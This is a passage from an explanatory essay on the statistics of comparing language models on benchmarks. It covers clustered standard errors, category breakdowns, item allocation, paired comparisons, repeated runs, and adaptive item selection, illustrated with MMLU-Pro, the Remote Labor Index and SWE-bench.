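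The evaluator adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If A's lead is the same in every subject, positive and negative deviations mostly cancel within each cluster. If A does unusually well in law, the law items have mostly positive deviations, which add up to a large total. When the subjects are equal in size, the clustered standard error is close to the standard deviation of the subject leads divided by $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of subjects, so anyone with the category table can estimate it.

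Miller's clusters are smaller than academic subjects. In reading tests, several questions concern the same passage, and in the multilingual mathematics benchmark MGSM, the same problem appears in several languages. Clustering made the standard error of a model's score 3.05 times as large on the reading benchmark DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on another reading benchmark, RACE-H. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, which implies an ICC of roughly 0.5. The ICC for calme and Reflection is only 0.036, but it multiplies the standard error by 5.6 because each subject contains so many items.

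An even more extreme case is *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance decisions with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Questions about the same rule had an average ICC of 0.90, and the correction widened the 95% interval for a score of 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. *DiagnosticIQ* concludes that three leading models within one point of each other are not statistically separable. That may be right, but the wider interval doesn't establish it, because this ICC describes single scores. A rule that is hard for all three models raises the ICC without making the gaps between their scores less certain.

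In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) compared five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model on the average of MMLU and a mathematics benchmark, GSM8K. When they treated MMLU's 57 subjects as a sample, instead of only its items, MMLU's share of the variance in this average rose from 9% to 87%. If GSM8K's contribution stayed the same, the total variance became nearly seven times as large. But the correlation between two versions' scores also rose, from 0.46 to 0.92, because the subjects differed greatly in difficulty and the versions scored low on the same ones. A rough calculation from these figures, which are medians, shows that the two changes almost exactly cancel, so the standard error of the gap between two versions stays about the same.

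In their check of the top claim on the Open LLM Leaderboard, sampling subjects also raised the standard error of the leader's margin only slightly, from 0.402 to 0.414 points. MMLU is one of six equally weighted benchmarks on that leaderboard, which limits how much its subjects could affect the error. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that every overall score has an error several times larger than reported.

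### Are the subjects fixed or a sample?

Whether to make the correction depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. If exactly these 14 subjects matter, in exactly these proportions, variation between them isn't chance error, because new items would come from the same subjects and calme's lead in each subject is part of the average. The standard error for calme and Reflection is then about 0.44 points. If the subjects stand for a wider range of work, it is 2.5 points.

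There is a similar choice about items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential items similar to those. NIST's announcement of the publication, *New Report*, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because generalized accuracy has to allow for the selection of items.

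*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes a code evaluation with repeated runs in which an interval that pooled all the runs was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new problems. Ye considers the fixed set the right target for reporting performance on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, and the wider population of problems the right target when the benchmark problems represent a kind of task.

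Generalized accuracy is accuracy on "similar" items, which could be new questions in MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects or questions in subjects it lacks, so an evaluator has to specify which. The evaluator can use the smaller standard error to test whether calme beats Reflection on new questions in those 14 subjects, but needs the larger one to test whether calme is more accurate on academic subjects in general.

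Psychologists have argued about this problem since at least the 1970s. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes Herbert Clark's "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". In the example, two experimenters test whether people respond differently to nouns and verbs, each using a different random selection of words. They can reach opposite, statistically significant conclusions because each has many participants but only one small set of words. Recruiting more people makes the result for those words more precise, but doesn't show whether it holds for other words. Similarly, adding law questions to an evaluation only makes the result for law more precise.

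*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues against always using the larger standard error. It simulated a population of 10 million in 100 groups, where a treatment helped half the groups and harmed the other half equally, so that its average effect was zero. In random samples that included people from all 100 groups, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average 95% of the time. Clustered intervals were about seven times as wide and contained it practically every time, so they were needlessly imprecise. If the 100 groups had been a random selection from 1,000, the clustered intervals would have been right and the ordinary ones wrong. The sample looks the same in both cases, so choosing between the intervals requires knowing how the data were collected and what the analyst wants to learn from them.

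Their analysis also covers the cases in between, where a benchmark includes a known share of all the subjects that matter. The variance between subjects then shrinks by that share. If MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects were a random half of those that mattered, the standard error for calme and Reflection would be about 1.8 points instead of 2.5, and the pair would be resolved again.

MMLU-Pro's builders didn't choose its subjects at random from all fields of human knowledge, and Yang and Chen say they don't claim that MMLU's subjects were chosen that way. The clustered standard error is therefore only a rough guide to how much the result depends on the choice of subjects. For a reader whose own work isn't 11% mathematics and 9% law, it is more informative than the ordinary standard error, which ignores that dependence entirely.

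The same problem arises when someone averages several benchmarks and treats the result as a measure of general ability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on four safety benchmarks, using four kinds of software around each model. Differences in which models did well on which benchmark accounted for about 59% of the variance. The study also estimated how well the models' relative positions would carry over to other benchmarks and software. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. With so few models and benchmarks, the study can't show whether the ranking would carry over well or hardly at all.

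### What the category scores can check

If A's lead is about the same in all 14 subjects, the ordinary and clustered standard errors nearly agree, and an evaluator can report the overall gap without deciding whether the subjects represent a wider set. A breakdown can show whether the lead is this consistent, though not whether unseen subjects matter. The joint test from the previous section checks this consistency formally, because the second part of $Q$ measures how much the lead varies between subjects.

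This test is likely to detect variation that greatly increases the standard error of the overall gap, but it may miss variation with a smaller effect. On a benchmark the size of MMLU-Pro, with the values from the first table, it has about a 90% chance of detecting leads that vary by 2 points, which would raise the standard error by 77%. If leads vary by 1 point, the chance is only about one in three, but the standard error would rise by just 24%.

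Category scores are useful even to someone who cares only about the overall result. A 2-point overall lead that comes entirely from one subject is much less likely to carry over to other subjects than a 2-point lead in every subject, but the usual standard error can be the same for both. Readers who see only the overall score can't check whether that standard error is too small.

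## Splitting finished results and spreading a fixed budget

Publishing category scores doesn't make the overall score any less precise. Once two models have answered all $N$ items, sorting the answers into categories discards none of them. If category $k$ has $n_k$ items and an observed gap $d_k$, the category gaps add back to the overall gap:

$$d = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,d_k.$$

The standard error can be rebuilt in the same way. The categories contain different items, so their chance errors are independent and their squared standard errors add, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

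$$\text{SE}^2 = \sum_k \left(\frac{n_k}{N}\right)^2\frac{\sigma_k^2}{n_k} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_k n_k\sigma_k^2.$$

If the variance per item is $\sigma_D^2$ in every category, the last sum is $N\sigma_D^2$ and the standard error is $\sigma_D/\sqrt{N}$, as it was before the split. In the earlier example of 1,000 items in two equal categories, A's lead was 4 points in one and 0 in the other, each with a standard error of 1.79. The average lead is 2 points, with a standard error of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1.79^2+1.79^2}$, or 1.26, the same as for the unsplit benchmark.

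The rebuilt standard error treats the mix of categories as fixed, so it is slightly smaller than the ordinary one when A's true lead differs between categories.

The sum works only if each item belongs to exactly one category. The skill tags of Moayeri and colleagues overlap, so adding up their skill scores would count an item with 20 tags four times as often as an item with 5.

The $\sqrt{K}$ loss therefore applies only to a category read on its own, and adding the categories back together undoes it. Narrowing a spectrometer's slits causes a loss that remains even after the readings are added. Suppose a user halves the width of both slits and covers the original range with two readings, each taking half the original time. With a continuous source, each reading collects an eighth of the original light. Together they collect a quarter, which halves the photon-limited signal-to-noise ratio.

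### Detectors that sort light instead of blocking it

An array detector, which has a row of pixels in place of the exit slit, is a closer match for a category breakdown. The entrance slit still blocks light, but the pixels only sort what gets through by wavelength. Wise (2023) explains in *Slit Width, Pixel Size and Spectral Resolution* that smaller pixels sample the image of the slit more faithfully, while larger ones each collect more light. Users can also add neighbouring pixels together afterwards, which is called binning.

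Ibsen Photonics' *Improving SNR by pixel binning* (2026) reports the signal-to-noise ratio in each pixel, calculated from fifty readings of a halogen lamp. Combining pixels in groups of four doubled the ratio, as the square-root rule predicts. The slit's image was about 5.5 pixels wide, so combining pixels in pairs would have lost little resolution, just as merging two categories that test the same skill loses no information about the models. Groups of four left only 1.4 combined pixels across the image, fewer than the two or three that Ibsen recommends.

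The one drawback of binning after the measurement is extra read noise, the fixed amount of noise a detector adds each time it reads out a pixel. Andor's *Pixel Binning in CCD Cameras* (2021) gives an example with four pixels that each hold 20 electrons of signal, with a read noise of 10 electrons. If the user reads the pixels separately and adds the results, the signal is 80 and the noise is $\sqrt{4\times10^2}$, or 20, for a signal-to-noise ratio of 4. Some detectors can combine the charge on the chip and read it once, which gives a ratio of 80/10, or 8.

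Andor's example leaves out photon noise. For a total signal of $S$ electrons in $K$ pixels with read noise $r$, the ratio after separate reading is

$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{S + Kr^2}}.$$

With photon noise included, the two ratios are 3.7 and 6.0, so separate reading lowers the ratio by less than Andor's figures suggest. With a thousand times as much light, the reduction is only 0.2%.

Charge combined on the chip can't be separated again. STScI's *Basic Operating Modes*, the handbook for one of the Hubble Space Telescope's spectrographs, warns that combining charge this way reduces resolution and lets defective pixels contaminate more of the data. About 5% of that detector's pixels were "hot" (falsely bright) in 2014. If they were scattered at random, combining pixels in fours would put at least one hot pixel in about 19% of the groups. Someone who has read the pixels separately can leave out the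 bad ones before adding. An evaluator with category scores can likewise leave out a subject whose answer key turns out to be wrong, but nobody can remove that subject using only the published overall score.

Evaluations have almost nothing like read noise. Labeling an item by category doesn't change its result, and counting right answers adds no random error. The closest equivalent is rounding, which adds an error of fixed size to each published category score. If a paper rounded its scores in 14 equal subjects to whole points, an overall gap calculated from them would typically be off by about 0.1 points. That is small compared with the standard error of 0.36 points on a benchmark the size of MMLU-Pro.

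### Counting every category equally

Adding the categories back together preserves precision only if each one counts in proportion to its items. Many evaluators instead take a plain average of the category scores, so that a large category doesn't dominate. The standard error of the gap is then given by

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \frac{\sigma_k^2}{n_k}.$$

For a benchmark with 900 items in one category, 100 in the other, and $\sigma_D = 0.4$ in both, weighting the categories by size gives a standard error of 1.3 points, and weighting them equally gives 2.1. Equal weighting is less precise because each item in the small category counts nine times as much as an item in the large one. The equal-weighted gap is only as precise as a gap on 360 equally weighted items, and the minimum detectable gap rises from 3.5 to 5.9 points.

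The loss is large because the category sizes are so unequal. They vary less in MMLU-Pro, where the largest subject has about 3.5 times as many items as the smallest, and weighting all 14 subjects equally would raise the standard error only from 0.36 to 0.39 points.

Equal weighting also estimates a different quantity. If A leads by 1 point in the large category and 5 in the small one, its overall lead is 1.4 points when the categories are weighted by size and 3 points when they are weighted equally. A buyer who expects to do both kinds of work equally often should use the 3-point figure, even though its standard error is larger.

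### Dividing a budget before the data exist

Finer categories can involve a tradeoff when the evaluator has not yet collected the items. An evaluator who can afford 1,000 new items has to divide them among the categories, and each item added to one category leaves one fewer for the others. The user of a monochromator has to divide measuring time between wavelengths in the same way.

Suppose 90% of the work the benchmark represents is of one kind and 10% is of another, again with $\sigma_D = 0.4$ in both. Proportional allocation divides the items according to each category's share of the work, and equal allocation gives both categories the same number of items. A compromise divides the items in proportion to the square roots of the shares. The table shows the standard errors in percentage points, with the overall gap weighted 90:10 under all three allocations.

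| Allocation | Items | Overall gap | Gap in the large category | Gap in the small category | Difference between the two gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900 and 100 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 4.22 |
| Square root | 750 and 250 | 1.34 | 1.46 | 2.53 | 2.92 |
| Equal | 500 and 500 | 1.62 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 2.53 |

Proportional allocation is best for finding out which model is better overall. Equal allocation is best for comparing the models within each category to the same precision, or for testing whether A's lead differs between categories, but it raises the standard error of the overall gap by 28%. The square-root rule seems like a good compromise, since it raises that standard error by only 6% and lowers the one in the small category by 37%. An evaluator who cares about only one category should use the whole budget on it.

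If the models disagree more often in some categories than in others, the overall gap can be made more precise still. One more item in category $k$, which makes up a share $w_k$ of the work, lowers the squared standard error by about $w_k^2\sigma_k^2/n_k^2$. As long as this reduction is larger in one category than in another, moving an item to the first one helps. At the best allocation it is the same everywhere, so

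$$n_k = N\,\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sum_j w_j\sigma_j}.$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, and it gives the smallest standard error for a weighted average at a fixed budget, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains. If every category has the same $\sigma_k$, it is identical to proportional allocation. Even when the $\sigma_k$ differ, its advantage is often small. Suppose the models disagree on 9% of items in the large category and 36% in the small one, so that $\sigma_k$ is 0.3 and 0.6. Neyman allocation assigns 818 and 182 items and lowers the overall standard error from 1.08 to 1.04 points, so it could match the precision of proportional allocation with about 7% fewer items.

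*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found a gain of similar size when estimating one model's accuracy. It grouped the items of MMLU-Redux, a benchmark derived from MMLU, by how uncertain a smaller model was about them. Proportional allocation reduced the average squared error to 91.4% of its value under random sampling, equal allocation to 90.9%, and an approximate Neyman allocation based on the smaller model to 83.7%. Neyman allocation would therefore need about 8% fewer items than proportional allocation to reach the same error. The gain could well be smaller for ordinary subject categories, which aren't designed to separate predictable items from unpredictable ones.

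The main difficulty is that $\sigma_k$ depends on results the evaluator doesn't have yet. *Position* (2025) proposes a two-step procedure for dividing up runs of a model. The evaluator first runs every question a few times in a pilot to estimate its variability, then divides the remaining runs by Neyman's formula. But according to *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026), earlier work found that errors in the pilot estimates can make this approach less efficient than an equal split.

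For example, if two models disagree on 16% of the items in a category, a pilot of 10 items has a 17% chance of containing no disagreements. If it does contain none, the estimated $\sigma_k$ is zero, and the formula assigns the category no further items.

Proportional allocation is a sensible default for the overall score when nothing is known about the variances. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that, of the fixed allocations it considers for checking a sample of a model's answers, proportional allocation gives the strongest guarantee. Benchmark builders have another reason to prefer it, because the best allocation for comparing one pair of models may be poor for the next.

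### The Remote Labor Index

These choices matter most when each item is expensive. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), AI agents attempt complete freelance projects, such as animating a product advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. The score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which human graders judge the agent's work at least as good as a professional's. The professionals who did the original work averaged 28.9 hours per project.

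Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published when that model was released in November 2026, gives Remote Labor Index scores of 21.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark has 240 projects in 23 categories. Mazeika and colleagues made 10 of them public and reserved the other 230 for scoring, and *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, from Scale Labs, which runs the grading, also gives 230 as the number scored. But the Scale Labs leaderboard lists more exact scores of 21.25% and 20.83%, which match 51 and 50 projects out of 240 but no whole number out of 230. The number scored can also vary between models, since Claude Fable 5's first score covered only 218 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

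Opus 5.5 therefore completed one more project than GPT-6 Astra. The published scores don't show how many projects both completed. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, both succeeded on about 31, Opus alone on 20 and Astra alone on 19. The standard error of the gap is then 2.6 points, more than six times the gap. The table gives the minimum detectable gap, in percentage points, for three possible correlations. An average category has between 10 and 11 projects.

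| Correlation between the models' results | All 240 projects | Average category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 4.7 | 22 |

The category figures are too optimistic because they rely on the normal approximation. With a correlation of 0.5, the two models would disagree on fewer than two projects in an average category, but a significant result requires at least six disagreements. In a category of ten projects, 80% power requires a true gap of about 67 points, even if the weaker model never succeeds where the stronger one fails. A breakdown into 23 categories therefore can't show where two models at this level differ, unless one is good at a kind of work that the other can hardly do.

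The benchmark covers nine of Upwork's broader headings. Grouping projects under those headings would give about 27 per category and a minimum detectable gap of roughly 22 points.

The full benchmark can still detect large improvements. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, 20 points above Opus 5.5. Assuming the same correlation, that lead is nearly seven standard errors, but it amounts to only about two projects in an average category. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, which is 3.3 points, or 1.3 standard errors, below Opus 5.5, so the order of those two could easily be due to chance. Scale Labs publishes no confidence intervals for the automation rate.

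A second metric on the same projects, "dollars earned", shows how much unequal weights can reduce precision. It adds up the prices of the projects that an agent completes. All the projects together are worth $143,991, and the most expensive is worth $22,500, almost 16% of the total. Even if the rest of the total were split among many tiny projects, this one project would limit the metric to the precision of about 41 equally weighted projects. In the first results, GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned more, $1,180 against $858. Each completed only four or five projects, so this reversal is very weak evidence about which agent is more useful.

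Adding enough projects for precise category scores would take a lot of grading time and money. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 520 projects, and detecting it in each of 23 categories takes about 12,000. Mazeika and colleagues had three people grade each result, and each person took 11.4 minutes on average, so grading 240 projects took roughly 137 hours per model. Grading 12,000 would take about 6,800 hours, and probably more now, because better work takes longer to check. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an agent spending limit of $50 per project for most models, which comes to as much as $600,000 for 12,000 projects.

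Automated grading would save much of the labour, but the Center for AI Safety found it unreliable. Its automated judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human graders, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. The judge ranked the models correctly but shrank the gap between these two from 2.1 points to 0.9.

A more realistic budget might pay for another 240 projects. The next table shows the minimum detectable gaps, in percentage points, for two ways of spending it. The figures are based on the normal approximation, 23 categories of equal size, a correlation of 0.5 and an overall score that still weights every category equally.

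| Where the 240 new projects go | Overall | One chosen category | Each other category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new projects | 7.4 | 35 | 35 |
| Spread over all categories | 5.2 | 25 | 25 |
| All in the chosen category | 7.2 | 7.2 | 35 |

Spreading the projects evenly helps a company that wants one agent for many kinds of work, but every category remains too small to be of much use on its own. An animation studio would do better to put all 240 projects into video and animation. It would learn roughly as much about that work as the present benchmark shows about all 23 categories together, but the overall comparison would hardly improve.

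## Reducing noise without merging categories

An evaluator who can't afford more projects like those in the Remote Labor Index can still measure the existing ones more precisely. Running each model several times, comparing models item by item and choosing informative items can all reduce chance error without making any category broader. Evaluations differ only partly from spectrometers in this respect. Adjusting the slit can't reduce noise without losing resolution, but spectroscopists have close equivalents for some of these methods, and the number of items in an evaluation limits how much repeated runs can help.

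### Pairing and averaging remove different noise

Suppose each model answers every item $K$ times and the evaluator averages the results. The standard error of the gap is then given by

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_{\text{data}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2}{K}\right).$$

The data variance $\sigma_{\text{data}}^2$ measures how much A's true lead varies from item to item. The prediction variance $\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2$ measures how much the difference between the models' results varies when both answer the same item repeatedly. With one run per item, the two add up to the $\sigma_D^2$ in the earlier formulas, and adding more runs per item shrinks only the prediction term.

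Pairing shrinks only the data part, because the two models' random variation on an item is independent and doesn't cancel.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang of Meta reports that a model's chance of success on each item typically follows something close to a Beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy. The model almost always gets many items right, almost always gets many others wrong, and is less predictable on the rest. Under this distribution, prediction noise makes up exactly half of the variance in one model's score.

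For two models with 50% accuracy, the variance per item in an unpaired comparison is $0.25 + 0.25$, or 0.5. Half of this is prediction noise. If each item is as hard for one model as for the other, the other half is shared difficulty. Pairing or averaging alone can therefore reduce the standard error by at most 29%, but together they would remove it. Real models differ in which items are hard for them, so some data noise remains.

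Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show this pattern. The figures are in percentage points and are for two models that solve about half of the problems.

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

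The smallest gap detectable with 80% power is 43% larger than the gap needed for significance. It falls from about 16 points in the first row to between 3 and 6 in the last.

With one run per item, the same distribution gives a paired variance of $p(1-p)$, which is equivalent to the correlation of 0.5 assumed in many of the earlier examples. If the distribution is right, most of the noise in those examples is prediction noise, and repeated runs could remove it.

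### What pairing saves

Pairing requires no new data if the item-level results are available. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons on the Open LLM Leaderboard, pairing reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. These factors closely matched the formula for two models of equal accuracy, $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. At a correlation of 0.9, which is common between versions of one model, pairing would reduce the number of items needed tenfold.

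Kotawala also tested the paired sample sizes on real results. For three pairs of models, he repeatedly drew the prescribed number of items and ran the paired test. The test detected the gap between the models in 80% to 83% of the draws, close to the intended 80%.

A common way to adjust for pairing is to multiply the per-model sample size for an unpaired comparison by $1-\rho$, but this can give only half the required number of items. A paired comparison of accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3 takes 1,028 items. For the unpaired comparison, three of the five formulas and calculators that Kotawala checked give 736 items per model. Multiplying this by $1-\rho$ gives 515, because the per-model figure accounts for only one model's variance.

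### Measuring the noise that repeated runs can remove

Sida Wang measured the noise in comparisons between more than 100,000 pairs of models, using item-level results from many benchmarks. Prediction variance is fairly easy to estimate from repeated answers to the same item. Data variance is harder to estimate because an average over a few answers still contains some prediction noise, which can be mistaken for real differences between items. In a test with five answers per item on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, estimates of the paired data variance were off by about 70% when this noise was not subtracted, even with 2,000 resampled items.

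With the correction, the data standard error on MATH500 was typically less than half the prediction standard error. Wang found that prediction noise also tends to be larger than data noise on other benchmarks at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each piece of its answer.

A lower temperature doesn't necessarily make a comparison more precise. On CRUXEval, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same. Lowering the temperature made the scores more repeatable, but averaging over repeated runs could then remove less of the noise.

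The largest noise reduction Wang reports comes from two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for models to fix. The data standard error was about one sixth of the prediction standard error. With one answer per problem, the paired gap was 1.7 standard errors, which was not significant. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. The formula above gives 3.6, so averaging the checkpoints reduced noise about as much as averaging five separate runs of one model would.

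### Can repeated runs make up for 14 categories?

Splitting a benchmark into 14 equal categories multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{14}$, or about 3.7. On HumanEval, pairing and averaging together reduced the standard error by a factor of roughly 3 to 6, which could offset the whole increase. But the earlier figures for MMLU-Pro's subjects already assumed a paired comparison, so of these two methods only averaging could reduce the error further. On HumanEval, averaging reduced it by a factor of 2 to 4.

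The next table gives the minimum detectable gap, in percentage points, for a category of 859 items with $\sigma_D = 0.4$. The first column compares the two standard errors.

| Prediction noise compared with data noise | 1 run | 4 runs | 16 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction noise | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Equal | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Twice as large (roughly MATH500) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
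| Six times as large (SWE-bench training runs) | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The whole benchmark can detect a gap of 1.0 point with one run per item. Repeated runs can let a single category match this only if prediction noise is at least 3.6 times as large as data noise. Even for the SWE-bench training runs, matching it would take 22 runs per item. Collecting 14 times as many items in the category would achieve the same with one run each, so repeated runs are an inefficient substitute for new items unless new items are expensive.

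The first row applies to benchmarks that score multiple-choice items by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. These benchmarks don't sample an answer from the model, so there is practically no prediction noise to average away.

### A less favourable measurement

Repeated runs helped much less in a study of single scores. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs for averaging to reduce.

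These results don't contradict Wang's, because they concern the uncertainty in one model's score rather than in a paired comparison. That uncertainty includes all the variation in difficulty between problems, most of which may cancel when two models are compared on the same problems. For the median model, the prediction variance was 0.34 times the data variance. Suppose two such models have success rates on individual problems that correlate at 0.9. The data variance of the gap between their scores is then a tenth of what it would be in an unpaired comparison, so the ratio rises to 3.4, and unlimited runs would roughly halve the standard error. At a correlation of 0.5, they would reduce it by 23%.

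Wang's most impressive reduction therefore depends on comparing closely related models. Repeated runs can greatly help a developer testing a small change to training, but they should help less when a buyer compares models from two companies, especially in a category where the models have different strengths. In the programming study, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking remained statistically indistinguishable, even with paired comparisons and five runs.

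Zhou and colleagues also worked out how to divide a budget between new items and repeated runs. If a new item costs $c_p$ and one run on it costs $c_g$, the best number of runs per item is

$$K^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{pred}}}{\sigma_{\text{data}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

For single scores on their benchmark, five runs per problem are best if a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a run. For a paired gap between two models, with prediction noise twice as large as data noise, five runs are best if a new problem costs about six times as much as running both models on it once. If new problems cost nothing, one run is always best.

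### Agents and small benchmarks

Repeated runs take the most computation for agents, which may need hundreds of steps to finish a task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, software and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Wang's distribution predicts a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.6 points for 500 tasks and accuracies between 20% and 80%, so the two studies agree well.

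Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model choose the same words every time, did not remove the variation. Small numerical differences in the computation can still change a word. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then differed slightly. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

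Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the median variation, detecting a 2-point gap with 80% power takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36. An attempt used about 426,000 tokens on average, so 36 runs on 500 tasks would use nearly 8 billion tokens per agent. The power calculations treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so they leave out data noise.

Prediction noise depends on the number of items in the same way as data noise, so it is larger in small categories. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic language models, gives results from three runs of each model on every benchmark. Nearly 90% of the results had a standard deviation below 1 point. The largest average standard deviation was 3.1 points, on a benchmark with 100 questions. Averaging three runs reduces that to 1.8 points, but the standard deviation between runs doesn't include the error from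 the choice of the 100 questions.

A standard deviation calculated from three scores is also typically off by about half. Item-level results from the same runs give a much more precise estimate. In Sida Wang's simulation with 100 items and five runs, the estimate based on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the item-level estimate.

Some repeated runs are unnecessary. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing an item or category once its estimate is precise enough or has stopped becoming more precise. In nine tests with about 200 items and ten planned runs of each, the method removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials. Its scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale.

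That comparison used the same items throughout, so it doesn't measure the error from having only 200 of them.

### When average accuracy is the wrong measure

With enough runs, an evaluator can detect differences that are too small to matter or that would disappear in use. Sida Wang gives the example of two models, one that answers each true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. Enough runs would show a statistically significant gap. But if each model answered each question many times and gave its most common answer, both would score practically 100%.

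Averaging can favour the less useful model. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of solving each item on any attempt, while model B always solves half of the items and never solves the others. B's average is 50% and A's is 10%. But if users can check answers and retry as often as they like, A is more useful because it eventually solves every item, while B still solves only half.

An agent's score can vary widely depending on how repeated attempts are counted. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. An evaluator should decide which of these measures matters before paying for more runs.

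### Choosing items by difficulty

Evaluators can also reduce noise by giving each model the items that are most informative about it. They learn little about a strong model from very easy items, or about a weak model from very hard ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from educational testing that chooses items one at a time.

They first used the results of 102 existing models to estimate how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a model has ability $\theta$, its chance of answering an item correctly is

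$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ its discrimination, which says how steeply the chance rises with ability. The information that the item provides about the model's ability is

$$I = a^2P(1-P).$$

For a given discrimination, an item is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of getting it right. It then provides about five times as much information as an item the model has a 95% chance of getting right. After each answer, the method updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative item left.

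Hofmann and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks, using checkpoints of six models in training. They measured how much each model's score fluctuated between checkpoints relative to its overall improvement. A perfectly steady improvement would give a value of about 1.

| Items per benchmark | Random items, scored by accuracy | Random items, scored by ability | Adaptively chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|
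| 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptively chosen items gave about as smooth a curve as 500 random ones. Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled items, with an average of 0.01 in a sample of 100 MMLU items, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

An error that affects every checkpoint equally leaves the curve smooth but can still make comparisons between models inaccurate. Hofmann and colleagues therefore also checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. Adaptive selection reduced the prediction error from 20.0 to 10.1 ranks with 10 items, but only from 9.1 to 8.3 with 500 items.

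### Small subsets and close models

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested whether small, carefully chosen subsets rank pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark. Using results from hundreds of models, they looked for the smallest gap between two models' scores at which a subset ranked them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 items, the best method needed a gap of 3 points on MMLU and 3.5 on MMLU-Pro.

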